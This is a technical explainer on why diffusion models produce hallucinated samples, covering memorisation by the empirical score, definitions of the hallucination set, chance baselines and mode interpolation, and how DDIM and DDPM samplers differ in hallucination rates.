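# Hallucination in diffusion models as a failure to generalise, and how training dynamics distinguish it from memorisation and correct generalisation

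## What does a diffusion model learn from a finite set of examples?

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove the noise in steps. The network learns to do this by training on clean examples with noise added to them. The set of clean examples is always finite. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs.

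The training examples are a sample from a larger population distribution. A collection of hand photographs, for instance, is a sample of all the photographs of hands that someone could have taken. A trained model can reproduce one of its training examples. It can also generate a new image that fits the population distribution, such as a normal hand that no camera ever recorded. A third possibility is a new image that has zero or negligible probability under the population distribution, such as a hand with six fingers. Researchers call this last outcome hallucination, which is different from the factual errors of language models that go by the same name.

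*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) names two properties that a good generator must combine. These are novelty, the absence of copying, and fidelity, closeness to the population distribution. Hallucinations lack fidelity. Taken literally, the standard training objective rewards neither property, and its exact solution copies the training set.

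### Noise, denoiser and score

Papers on diffusion models use the word "time" for two unrelated quantities. One is the noise level, which falls to zero as the model generates a sample. The other is training time, the number of optimisation steps taken so far. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment with 1,000 noise "timesteps" and 10,000 training epochs, or passes through the training set. Every sample in that experiment goes through the whole noise scale, however long the network has trained.

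Write σ for the noise level. The forward noising process takes a clean example y and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of its coordinates (for an image, each pixel value):

x = y + σn, where n is standard Gaussian noise.

When σ is large, x is practically indistinguishable from pure noise. Many papers use a form that also shrinks the clean example as the noise grows, x_t = √a_t · y + √(1 − a_t) · n, where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Dividing x_t by √a_t gives the first form with σ = √((1 − a_t)/a_t), so results can be converted between the two notations.

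A denoiser D(x; σ) takes a noisy input and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean example. The denoising loss, in the notation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, is the average squared error of that estimate:

L(D; σ) = E ‖D(y + σn; σ) − y‖²

L(D; σ) is the average error over training examples y and noise vectors n at noise level σ. The full objective is a weighted average of L(D; σ) over noise levels. Each training step draws some examples, noise levels and noise vectors, computes the error, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

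The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, ∇ log p(x; σ). It points in the direction in which noisy data become more common. For the denoiser with the smallest possible loss, the two objects carry the same information:

∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x)/σ²

This is why the training method is called denoising score matching. Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean example, and dividing their prediction by −σ also gives the score.

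To generate a sample, Karras and colleagues start from pure noise and follow the differential equation dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ))/σ down to σ = 0. The simplest numerical solver turns the equation into a rule for moving from one noise level to the next:

x_next = (σ_next/σ) · x + (1 − σ_next/σ) · D(x; σ)

Each step therefore mixes the current noisy image with the denoiser's guess, and the last step, where σ_next = 0, outputs the guess alone. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a deterministic sampler of this kind, so the initial noise determines the final image. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is a random sampler that adds a little new noise after each denoising step, so the same initial noise can lead to many different images.

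### The exact minimiser

On a finite dataset, anyone can write down the best possible denoiser without training a network. Suppose the training examples are y₁, …, y_N, and let g be the Gaussian density with standard deviation σ. A noisy input x could have come from any of the examples, and its contribution to the loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ g(x − yᵢ) ‖D(x; σ) − yᵢ‖²

If D can be any function at all, its value at one x places no constraint on its value at another, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for every x. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x; σ) to zero gives Σᵢ g(x − yᵢ)(D(x; σ) − yᵢ) = 0. The solution is a weighted average of the training points:

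D_emp(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that x came from example i, given that it came from the training set. The matching score, (D_emp(x; σ) − x)/σ², is the empirical score. At high noise the weights are nearly equal and the output approaches the average of the whole dataset, which for photographs is a grey blur. At low noise the nearest example dominates. If y_m is nearest to x and y_j is any other example, the ratio of their weights is

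w_j/w_m = exp(−(‖x − y_j‖² − ‖x − y_m‖²)/2σ²)

and since the difference in the exponent is positive, the ratio falls to zero as σ does. The last sampling step outputs D_emp itself, so it outputs the nearest training example. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, work through this limit for deterministic and random samplers and reach the same endpoint for both. The result also follows from the path as a whole. Sampling with the empirical score exactly reverses the process that added noise to the training set, as Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, points out, and the reversal can only end where the noising began.

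Real networks can come close to this solution. Gu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40,000 epochs, and more than 90% of its samples were copies. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A comparable model trained on all 50,000 images for the usual 4,000 epochs produced no copies.

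### Why the loss stays above zero

Even D_emp makes errors. When the noise is strong enough, several clean examples could have produced the same noisy input, and no denoiser can determine which one did. The best estimate is their weighted average, which generally equals none of them. The remaining error comes from the spread of the candidates around that average. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* that the minimum loss is exactly the variance of the clean example given the noisy input, averaged over noisy inputs.

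They also estimated the minimum loss for three image datasets. For each dataset, it stays near zero up to a critical noise level, rises quickly beyond it, and levels off at the variance of the dataset. The critical level is lowest for CIFAR-10 because its images have only 32 × 32 pixels, and with fewer dimensions, noisy versions of different images overlap at lower noise levels. A given loss can therefore result from either a poor network or a noise level at which the minimum itself is high.

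The loss of any other denoiser is this minimum plus a penalty:

L(D; σ) = L(D_emp; σ) + E ‖D(x; σ) − D_emp(x; σ)‖²

Gu and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for scores. Only the second term depends on the network, so reducing the training loss at a given noise level always brings the network closer to the function that copies the training examples, on average over noised training data.

### An example with two training points

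Chen uses the smallest dataset that shows the effect: two numbers, −1 and +1. The weighted average becomes

D_emp(x; σ) = (exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) − exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²)) / (exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²))

Expanding the squares and cancelling the common factors leaves (exp(x/σ²) − exp(−x/σ²))/(exp(x/σ²) + exp(−x/σ²)), which is tanh(x/σ²). This is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1, with slope 1/σ² at zero.

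| Noise level σ | Best estimate at x = 0.1 | Best estimate at x = 0.5 | Slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 25 |

At σ = 1, an input of 0.5 is only weak evidence of which point it came from. The point +1 gets a weight of 0.73 and −1 gets 0.27, so the estimate is 0.46. At σ = 0.2, the same input almost certainly came from +1, and the estimate differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion. As the noise falls further, the curve approaches a step that sends every negative input to −1 and every positive input to +1. The data have a variance of 1, and the smallest possible loss is about 0.45 at σ = 1 and practically zero at σ = 0.2.

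A three-step run of the deterministic sampler shows the copying. It starts at x = 0.5 with σ = 1, where the best estimate is 0.46. The step to σ = 0.5 averages these two values and gives x = 0.48. The best estimate there is 0.96, and the step to σ = 0.2 gives x = 0.77. The best estimate is now 1.00, and the final step to σ = 0 outputs it. Any other positive starting value also ends at +1 if the steps are fine enough.

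### New samples require a departure from the minimiser

A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly and is sampled exactly generates only training examples. As *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2025) observes, a model can therefore generate something new only if the minimisation or the sampling is inexact. In the two-point example, inexact sampling is enough. Even with a perfect denoiser, a sampler that jumps from x = 0.5 at σ = 1 straight to zero noise outputs 0.46, which is not in the training set.

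Minimisation can be imperfect for several reasons. Gu and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent the exact minimiser, or that the optimiser may get stuck before reaching it. Farghly and colleagues show mathematically that the randomness of gradient-based training can limit how strongly the learned score depends on any single example. Training may also stop before the model starts copying its examples, which happens late when the dataset is large. Near a steep step like the one above, networks tend to learn a smoother curve, which maps some starting noise to values between −1 and +1.

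Whether such a value is a success depends on facts outside the training set. An output of 0.3 is a valid new sample if the population distribution is uniform between −1 and +1, but a hallucination if the population consists of two tight clusters around −1 and +1, even if the two training points, the network and the loss are identical in both cases. The loss penalises a departure from D_emp only by its size, so it does not favour departures that lead to valid samples. Departing from D_emp does not guarantee useful samples either. Marion and Wu point out that a model generating pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity.

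### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label from an input, a large network can match every training label and still predict well on new inputs. Theorists call this benign overfitting. It is possible because the training loss constrains the function only at the training inputs. Infinitely many functions pass through those points, and training may produce one that also gives sensible predictions between them.

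In theory, the denoising objective leaves a diffusion model no freedom to choose its outputs away from the training examples. Gaussian noise spreads each example over the whole space, so the loss determines the optimal output at every possible input. Farghly and colleagues stress that the empirical score is the only minimiser of this loss. Marion and Wu conclude that complete memorisation and generalisation exclude each other in diffusion models, although the two can coexist in supervised learning.

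In practice the model keeps some freedom, because noisy training inputs fall in some regions of the space more often than in others. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in high dimensions, noisy versions of a training image nearly all lie in a thin shell around it, at a distance of about σ√d, where σ is the noise level and d is the number of coordinates. At most noise levels the shells around different images do not overlap. Training inputs come almost entirely from inside the shells, where the correct output is the image at the centre.

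In a large pretrained model for ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, Song and colleagues found that sampling paths left the shells within the first few steps. Across four model sizes, larger networks matched the empirical score more closely inside the shells and less closely outside them. When the researchers added noise to a training image and had the largest model denoise it, the model recovered the original at all but the highest noise levels. The same network can therefore restore its training images almost perfectly and still generate new ones from pure noise.

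These measurements cover one family of networks on one dataset, though a synthetic Gaussian dataset gave the same pattern. In them, the departure that matters occurs in a region where the loss barely constrains the network. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates from the shells, which can produce a hand with five fingers or one with six.

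## How does a hallucination differ from a copy and from a correct new sample?

A model can generate a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered hand that both differ from every training image. Only the population distribution separates them, so the formal definition of hallucination rests on that distribution. For a population with density q, Aithal and colleagues define the hallucination set as

H_ε = {x : q(x) < ε}

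where ε is zero or a vanishingly small positive number. Taken literally, this set is empty when ε = 0, because a density is never negative. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, use q(x) ≤ ε instead, which puts the points of zero density inside the set. They then divide the remaining points by their distance from the training examples y₁, …, y_N:

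- The memorisation region M contains the points outside H_ε for which minᵢ d(x, yᵢ) ≤ δ.
- The generalisation region G contains all other points outside H_ε.

Here d is a distance function and δ is a threshold. A sample in M is a copy, and a sample in G is a valid new sample. The three regions cover the whole space without overlapping, so the rates of hallucinations, copies and valid new samples add up to 100%. As Bhosale and colleagues point out, a method that reduces hallucinations must therefore produce more copies, more valid new samples, or both.

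Density takes priority over distance in this scheme. If a model reproduces a training photograph but adds a sixth finger, the result counts as a hallucination even if it lies within δ of the original.

### What ε, δ and the distance decide

In some datasets ε can be zero. Aithal and colleagues built Simple Shapes, a set of black-and-white images with three columns. The left column may contain a triangle, the middle one a square and the right one a pentagon, each with probability 0.5, so an image with two triangles has a probability of zero.

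A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so with ε = 0 no sample would be a hallucination. For mixtures of Gaussian clusters, Bhosale and colleagues therefore count a sample as a hallucination if it lies more than six standard deviations from every cluster centre. One of their populations has clusters at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.035, so a sample between 1.21 and 1.29, for example, is a hallucination. The six-deviation limit corresponds to an ε of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and about two in a billion genuine samples fall outside it. With a limit of three standard deviations, about 2,700 genuine samples per million would count as hallucinations. The standard diffusion model in this experiment produced only about 52 hallucinations per million samples, so the looser limit would have hidden them among false positives.

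The right ε also depends on the units of the data. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 divides the density by 10ⁿ, where n is the number of coordinates, so an ε that suits one dataset may be useless for another.

The threshold δ sets how far a sample can be from a training example and still count as a copy. For images of chessboards, Bhosale and colleagues require an exact match between positions. Generated photographs almost never match a training image in every pixel, even when a viewer would call the two identical, so δ has to be positive. A small δ misses slightly distorted copies, and a large one counts valid new samples as copies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) set δ from the data, as a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

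The result also depends on the distance function. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that many new images on CIFAR-10 have small pixel distances to several training images, and it also compares 2,048 extracted features. Feature comparisons can fail too. According to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a copy-detection measure called SSCD can miss a near-identical image that differs from the original in a small region. The paper separately categorises images that copy only the foreground or only the background of a training image. A distance over the whole image may place these partial copies in G.

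### Why absence from the training set is not enough

The chessboard dataset of Bhosale and colleagues contains 190,000 images, but there are about 10⁴⁴ valid positions, so almost every valid position is missing from the training set, as is every invalid one. A generated board's absence from the training set is therefore not evidence of whether it is valid.

Whether an image counts as a hallucination also depends on which population the researchers have in mind, as in the two-point example. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing exactly five fingers. They define a counting hallucination as a clear image that breaks the counting rule of the training data, so a clear image of a hand with any other number of fingers qualifies. This definition works because the researchers selected the photographs by that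 rule, so new photographs selected the same way would also follow it. A small number of real hands have six fingers, however, and a realistic picture of one would be a hallucination relative to the five-finger population but could be a valid sample from the population of all human hands.

In Marion and Wu's terms, a sample that is not in the training set is novel, but it may still have low fidelity. A model that only copies its training data has high fidelity and no novelty.

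Fidelity in their sense describes a model's whole output, whereas the three regions classify one sample at a time. If a model always generates the same valid new chessboard, all its samples lie in G, but its fidelity is very poor because it misses the rest of the population. A sample's region also does not show whether the sample is a spurious state, which is a stable endpoint of generation that is not a training example. Marion and Wu treat a formal definition of generalisation for a whole model as an open problem.

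### A worked example with four bits

In a simple example, the population consists of all four-bit strings with an even number of ones, each equally likely. Of the 16 possible strings, eight are valid: 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. The training set contains 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. Because the strings are discrete, ε and δ can both be zero, so any string with an odd number of ones is a hallucination, and only an exact match to a training string is a copy.

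| Model | Copies | Valid new samples | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule and samples all 16 strings equally | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Matches the population exactly | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Samples only training strings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model that ignores the rule has learned nothing, yet half of its samples are valid and a quarter are copies. Half of the perfect model's samples are copies, because half of the valid strings are in the training set. A copy rate or a validity rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance.

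One rate on its own can also be misleading. A model that returns a training string a third of the time and otherwise picks any of the 16 strings at random has a copy rate of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%. This matches the perfect model's rate, but a third of the mixed model's samples are hallucinations. The share of copies among valid samples is more informative here. It is 75% for the mixed model and 50% for both the perfect model and the model that ignores the rule, so a share above 50% indicates memorisation whether or not the model has learned the rule.

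These four training strings also fit a narrower rule, in which the first two bits are equal and so are the last two. No other strings fit it. If that rule defined the true population, 0101 would be a hallucination and the memoriser would be the perfect model.

### Chance baselines in larger experiments

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the parity rule to images of eight parentheses, in which left and right parentheses must each occur an even number of times. The researchers train on half of the valid images, so the baselines are the same as in the four-bit example. With 16 parentheses, they train on 5% of the valid images. A model that ignores the rule would then produce 2.5% copies, 47.5% valid new samples and 50% hallucinations, and a perfect model would produce 5% copies.

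Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, give general formulas. Their images have b black or white pixels in groups of k, and every group must have even parity. With N training images, the baselines are:

- validity rate of random images: 2^(−b/k)
- copy rate of a model that ignores the rule: N · 2^(−b)
- copy rate of a perfect model: N · 2^(−b(k−1)/k)

Setting b = k = N = 4 gives 50%, 25% and 50%, as in the table. Wang and colleagues use 36 pixels and, in many runs, 4,096 training images. Half of all random images obey the rule if all 36 pixels form one group, but only 1.6% do if the pixels form six groups of six. A validity rate of 50% would therefore be no better than chance with one group but strong evidence of learning with six. A perfect model for groups of six would reproduce a training image only about four times in a million samples, so even a copy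 rate of 1% would indicate memorisation.

Comparing parts of images changes the baseline again. Wang and colleagues also check whether each generated group appears in the training images, and find little evidence of novelty at that level. For groups of six, however, only 32 patterns are valid, and the 24,576 groups in the training images are practically certain to include all of them, so even a perfect model would have a group-level copy rate of 100%. It could produce novel images only by combining familiar groups in new ways.

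Some models produce valid new samples less often than chance would. Lu and colleagues trained networks on images of four handwritten digits, in which the top pair and the bottom pair must have the same sum. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 are valid, and the researchers kept 200 of these out of the training set. Digits chosen at random would form one of those 200 combinations 2% of the time. The trained networks did so in less than 0.5% of samples, which suggests that training had biased them towards the combinations in the training set.

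No such formulas exist for photographs, so researchers use held-out images to estimate how close to the training set a sample would fall by chance. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan and colleagues, 2020) looks for samples that lie closer to the training set than held-out data do. Majhi and Bagchi show that this baseline can mislead. They drew 200 training points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, then sampled from a Gaussian 30% narrower without using those points. The test still indicated copying, because samples near the centre lie closer to all real points, including those outside the training set.

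### Malformed samples

Experiments often need a fourth category for generated images with unreadable parts, because the rule can't be checked on them. Lu and colleagues put an image in this category when character recognition fails on it. Wang and colleagues do so when at least one pixel is too far from both black and white, for example by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Malformed samples belong to the hallucination set under the density definition, because the population contains no unreadable symbols. The experiments treat them as a separate category because failing to form a symbol is a different error from arranging readable symbols wrongly.

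Fu and colleagues measured both errors in generated hands. They trained one network to select hands whose fingers were clear enough to count, and its selections agreed with human judgement in over 96% of cases. They trained a second network to count the fingers. When they raised the number of DDIM sampling steps from 25 to 100, unreadable hands fell from 18.1% to 10.6% of all samples, but clear hands with the wrong number of fingers rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

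They conclude that extra steps tend to make counting errors worse, but much of the rise in errors occurred because more hands had become clear enough to count. Among the readable hands, the share with a wrong count rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%.

Bhosale and colleagues use a different definition of hallucination, which includes missing, extra and malformed fingers. Their rates for hands are therefore not comparable with the counting rates of Fu and colleagues.

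### When nobody knows the true distribution

Nobody can compute q(x) for natural images and videos. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* that this rules out identifying the hallucination set directly. The density that the trained model assigns to a sample is not a reliable substitute for q(x), because a model can assign high density to something impossible. Their example is a video of a ball that bounces higher each time with no added energy.

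Diffusion models can assign high density to unrealistic images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images that diffusion models give the highest density. They found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its density. A cut-off on the model's density would therefore accept many blurred images and might reject detailed, realistic ones.

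Testing for copies requires only the training data, but testing whether a model has learned the true distribution is much harder with natural images, where researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers therefore build datasets whose rules they know, so that a program can check whether a chessboard is legal, a playing card has the right number of symbols, or a string has even parity. Wang and colleagues chose synthetic rules for this reason.

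Bhosale and colleagues calibrate their detectors to accept every real image. This guards against false alarms but does not show that the detectors catch every hallucination. For ImageNet they had no detector, so they measured how much the generated images overlap with real ones in a feature space. They describe reliable detection in natural images as an open problem.

A rule check also detects only violations of that rule. A hand with five fingers passes a finger count even if the thumb is on the wrong side, so the measured hallucination rate can be too low. In the parity datasets and the Gaussian mixtures, the rule or formula describes the population completely, so researchers can classify every readable sample exactly.

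## Why do models generate samples that lie between the kinds of data they saw?

Real data often fall into separate clusters. The population distribution then has a peak in density, or mode, at each cluster and almost no probability in the gaps. Diffusion models nevertheless generate some samples in the gaps, a failure that Aithal and colleagues named mode interpolation. They define it as generating a hallucination that lies on the line between two points x and y of the population, at θx + (1 − θ)y.

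Their explanation rests on the shape of the score. Their simplest population has three equally likely Gaussian clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Near the midpoint of the first gap, with u = x − 1.5, the true score without added noise is

∇ log p(x) = 200 tanh(200u) − 400u

The score is −189 at x = 1.49, which pushes a sample left towards the cluster at 1, and +189 at x = 1.51, which pushes it right towards the cluster at 2. A neural network tends to replace this abrupt change with a gentler slope, which creates a zone where the push is too weak to carry a sample to either cluster before denoising ends.

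### Experiments with known clusters

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from the three clusters and generated 100 million samples, enough to make rare outcomes visible. Some samples fell in the gaps between clusters, where there were no training points, and these were rarer farther from the clusters. The learned score changed smoothly where the true score jumps, mainly during the last 20 of the 1,000 noise steps. When the researchers generated samples with the true score instead of the network, they found no interpolation.

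The rate depended on three factors:

- **Dataset size.** Interpolation declined as the number of training points rose from 25,000 to 500,000.
- **Distance between clusters.** When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between the second and third clusters than between the first and second.
- **Sampling steps.** Using more steps produced fewer samples in the gaps.

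A second experiment used 25 clusters in a square grid and 100,000 training points. The model placed samples between neighbouring clusters in the same row or column, but not along the diagonals. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, the cells' diagonals became horizontal and vertical, and the model left the horizontal ones empty. The pattern therefore depends on the distances between clusters, not on the coordinate axes.

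Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) show in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* that the reason is geometric. For any point and any rectangle, the squared distances from the point to two opposite corners add up to the same total as the squared distances to the other two. A point equally far from both ends of a diagonal must therefore be at least as close to one of the remaining corners. This means no sample can be balanced between two diagonally opposite clusters alone, but a sample halfway along a side of the cell can be balanced between the two clusters at the ends of that side.

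### From clusters of numbers to images

Mode interpolation is harder to identify in images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 images from the Simple Shapes dataset, in which no image contains the same shape twice. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape, such as one square above another.

The researchers argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. The generated images are not averages of training images, because averaging an image with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two half-transparent squares, and the model drew two solid ones. When the researchers projected the activations of the network's middle layer onto a plane using t-SNE, the images with two squares appeared between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom.

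This is weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and an image that shares features with two groups may appear between them for many reasons. Two solid squares could also result from local generation bias, the tendency to restore each region of an image from that region alone.

The evidence from photographs is weaker still. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 pictures of hands against a white background. Among the generated hands they labelled themselves, 88 had five fingers and 40 had missing or extra fingers. Since nobody knows the true score for hands, the researchers could not repeat the comparison or the control run from the Gaussian experiments. They suggest that mode interpolation may explain extra fingers, by analogy with the extra squares.

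### How much smoothing does it take?

The dataset with two training points, −1 and +1, gives a sense of the scale. Its exact denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), with slope 1/σ² at zero. Suppose that a network can follow this curve only until the slope reaches a cap K, which happens at σ = 1/√K. At lower noise levels, the network uses a straight line with slope K in the middle:

D(x; σ) = Kx for |x| ≤ 1/K, and −1 or +1 outside this region

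In the central region, the sampling equation dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ becomes dx/dσ = −(K − 1)x/σ. Its solution is

x(σ_end) = x(σ_start) · (σ_start/σ_end)^(K − 1)

For K = 2, the cap takes effect at σ = 0.707. As σ then falls to 0.01, a sample's distance from zero grows by a factor of about 71. To stay in the central region, |x| < 0.5, a sample must therefore start within 0.5/71 ≈ 0.007 of zero when the cap takes effect. The noisy data have a density of about 0.21 near zero at that point, so about 2 × 0.007 × 0.21 ≈ 0.3% of samples stay in the region. The last sampling step outputs Kx, which places these samples between −1 and +1. All other samples end exactly on a training point.

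| Cap on the slope, K | Share left in the gap, stopping at σ = 0.01 | Share left in the gap, stopping at σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

The exact slope at σ = 0.01 is 10,000, but capping it at 3 still sends nearly every sample to a training point. How far the slope exceeds 1 matters most. If the slope is above 1, samples move away from the midpoint, and the gap slowly empties as the noise falls. Samples stay where they are if it is exactly 1 and move towards the midpoint if it is below 1.

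Training does little to correct the error because few noisy training inputs fall in the gap at low noise. For data with variance 1 and K = 2, the cap raises the denoising loss by about 0.0002 at σ = 0.2 and by less than 10⁻⁹ at σ = 0.1.

Trained networks can smooth more strongly than this. Chen fitted small networks to the score of the same two-point dataset, with a penalty on large weights. The learned curves closely matched a formula with a straight middle section, and this section became flatter as the penalty increased. Chen also proved that, at low noise, curves of this form are nearly the smoothest that achieve a given small loss.

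In Chen's formula, the middle section begins at a distance of κσ from each training point, where σ is the noise standard deviation and a smaller κ means more smoothing. The corresponding denoiser has a slope of 1/(1 − κσ) there, which falls towards 1 as σ approaches 0, so samples in the middle section never leave it, however long sampling continues. The share of samples in this section is roughly the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by κ standard deviations, which is 16% for κ = 1 and 2.3% for κ = 2.

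### Testing the link between smoothness and hallucination

If smoothing causes interpolation, making the learned score smoother should produce more samples in the gaps. Bhosale and colleagues tested this on their three Gaussian clusters. One passage of their paper gives the standard deviation as 0.35 instead of 0.035. This must be a slip, because with 0.35, clusters 0.5 apart would overlap and no point between them would count as a hallucination.

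The researchers smoothed the learned score by penalising large network weights more strongly and by using fewer training points. Each change increased the number of samples between the clusters. Some hallucinations remained even without the weight penalty, so ordinary training already smooths the score enough to produce them.

Dataset size had a large effect on images too. On Simple Shapes, the hallucination rate of a standard model fell from 89.7% with a quarter of the training set to 57.2% with half and 29.5% with all of it. These rates are not comparable with the 5% of Aithal and colleagues, because Bhosale and colleagues also count missing shapes and shapes in the wrong column. The trend is consistent with smoothing but does not show that smoothing is the cause, since a smaller dataset gives the network less information of every kind.

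For images of hands, Bhosale and colleagues report a positive correlation between hallucinations and the error of the learned score, with an R² of 0.44, so the error accounts for less than half of the variation. The error is also an indirect measure of smoothness, because a score can be wrong without being too smooth. The researchers had no true score to compare against, so they used the noise they had added to each image. Even a perfect denoiser would show an error by this measure, just as its loss stays above zero.

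They also offer a mathematical argument. Let x be a point at distance δ from the data. Let S be the largest size of the learned score near the data, L its Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which it changes), and C_b the lowest density that the model assigns to any point of the data. Their Proposition 4.1 is that the model's density at x satisfies

p_θ(x) ≥ C_b · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

The proof follows the log density along the straight line from the nearest data point to x. The score is the slope of the log density, so if the score is limited, the log density can drop only a limited amount along that line. If S and L are small, the model must put some probability outside the data. Bhosale and colleagues conclude that L is the main driver of hallucinations, and designed a training penalty to increase it.

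The proposition does not support that conclusion by itself, because it gives only a lower bound. Raising L lowers the guaranteed minimum, but the actual density can stay high. For example, a model could have a very steep score inside each cluster and still spread some probability evenly across the gap. Showing that a sharper score prevents hallucinations would require an upper bound.

The proposition can be proved without the Lipschitz constant L. Since the size of the score never exceeds S along the line, the log density can fall by at most Sδ, so p_θ(x) ≥ C_b · exp(−Sδ), which is a stronger bound than the proposition gives. L matters only if S is replaced by the size of the score at the nearest data point. The case for smoothing as a cause therefore depends on the experiments, above all the control run with the true score.

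### The sampler also matters

The control run suggests that imperfect learning is one cause, but the sampler also affects how often a trained network hallucinates. Ashiq and colleagues trained a network on a grid of 25 clusters and generated 100,000 samples from it with each of two samplers. With DDIM, which is deterministic, 7.8% of samples ended between clusters, compared with 0.5% with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step.

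DDIM had the higher rate at every number of steps the researchers tested, so the difference is not explained by the fact that DDIM usually runs with fewer steps (50 against 1,000 in this study). DDIM also did worse on images that should contain exactly three triangles.

Their analysis divides the end of sampling into two phases. A sample first moves onto the line between its two nearest clusters, then along that line towards one of them. The midpoint is an unstable equilibrium, like the top of a hill, where a ball can rest but rolls away after the slightest push. Near the midpoint, the sample's distance from it grows at the rate

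λ = ℓ²/(4v) − 1

where ℓ is the distance between the clusters and v is the combined variance of a cluster and the noise. For the two-point dataset, ℓ = 2 and v = σ², so λ = 1/σ² − 1. This is the slope of the exact denoiser minus 1, and it corresponds to K − 1 in the capped example.

The time a DDIM sample needs to escape the midpoint grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by its starting distance from the midpoint. A sample that starts close enough is still in the gap when sampling ends. DDPM's added noise can push the sample away from the midpoint. The researchers prove that the probability of a DDPM sample ending near the midpoint has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as the total added noise grows.

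They derive these results for the exact score, and an appendix to the paper reconciles them with the control run. With the exact score and sufficiently fine steps, both samplers reproduce the population distribution, so their hallucination rates are practically zero. The trap at the midpoint still exists, but almost no sample enters it. When the researchers started samples near the midpoint with only a few steps left, DDIM got stuck even with the exact score, while DDPM escaped.

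A learned score sends more samples into the trap. The researchers measured how many entered a region around the midpoint during the last 11 DDIM steps, or the equivalent period for DDPM, and how many of those ended as hallucinations:

| Sampler | Entered the middle region | Hallucinated after entering | Hallucinated without entering | Total hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 9.9% | 73.5% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
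| DDPM | 4.2% | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Most hallucinations passed through the region, which is unsurprising because it covers the middle 70% of the line between two clusters. DDIM's lower escape rate explains more of the difference in hallucination rates between the samplers than its higher entry rate does. With its escape rate unchanged, DDIM would have had a hallucination rate of about 3.7% if its samples had entered the region as rarely as DDPM's. The rate would have been about 1.6% if they had instead entered as often as before but escaped as easily as DDPM's.

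Errors in the score can also change the trap. Ashiq and colleagues show that an error can speed up the escape or slow it down, depending on the error's direction. A large enough error turns the hilltop into a valley that attracts samples, as in the capped example when K is below 1. DDPM is more robust to such errors because its noise moves samples even where the score does not.

Even with the exact score, very coarse steps can produce samples that lie between the kinds of data, as the single jump to zero noise does in the two-point example. More steps do not always help with images, however. Bhosale and colleagues varied the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a model of chessboards, and the hallucination rate stayed between 62% and 70% with no clear trend. A board with two white kings breaks a rule about the whole image, and finer steps cannot correct this if the network has not learned the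 rule.

### Do small errors accumulate?

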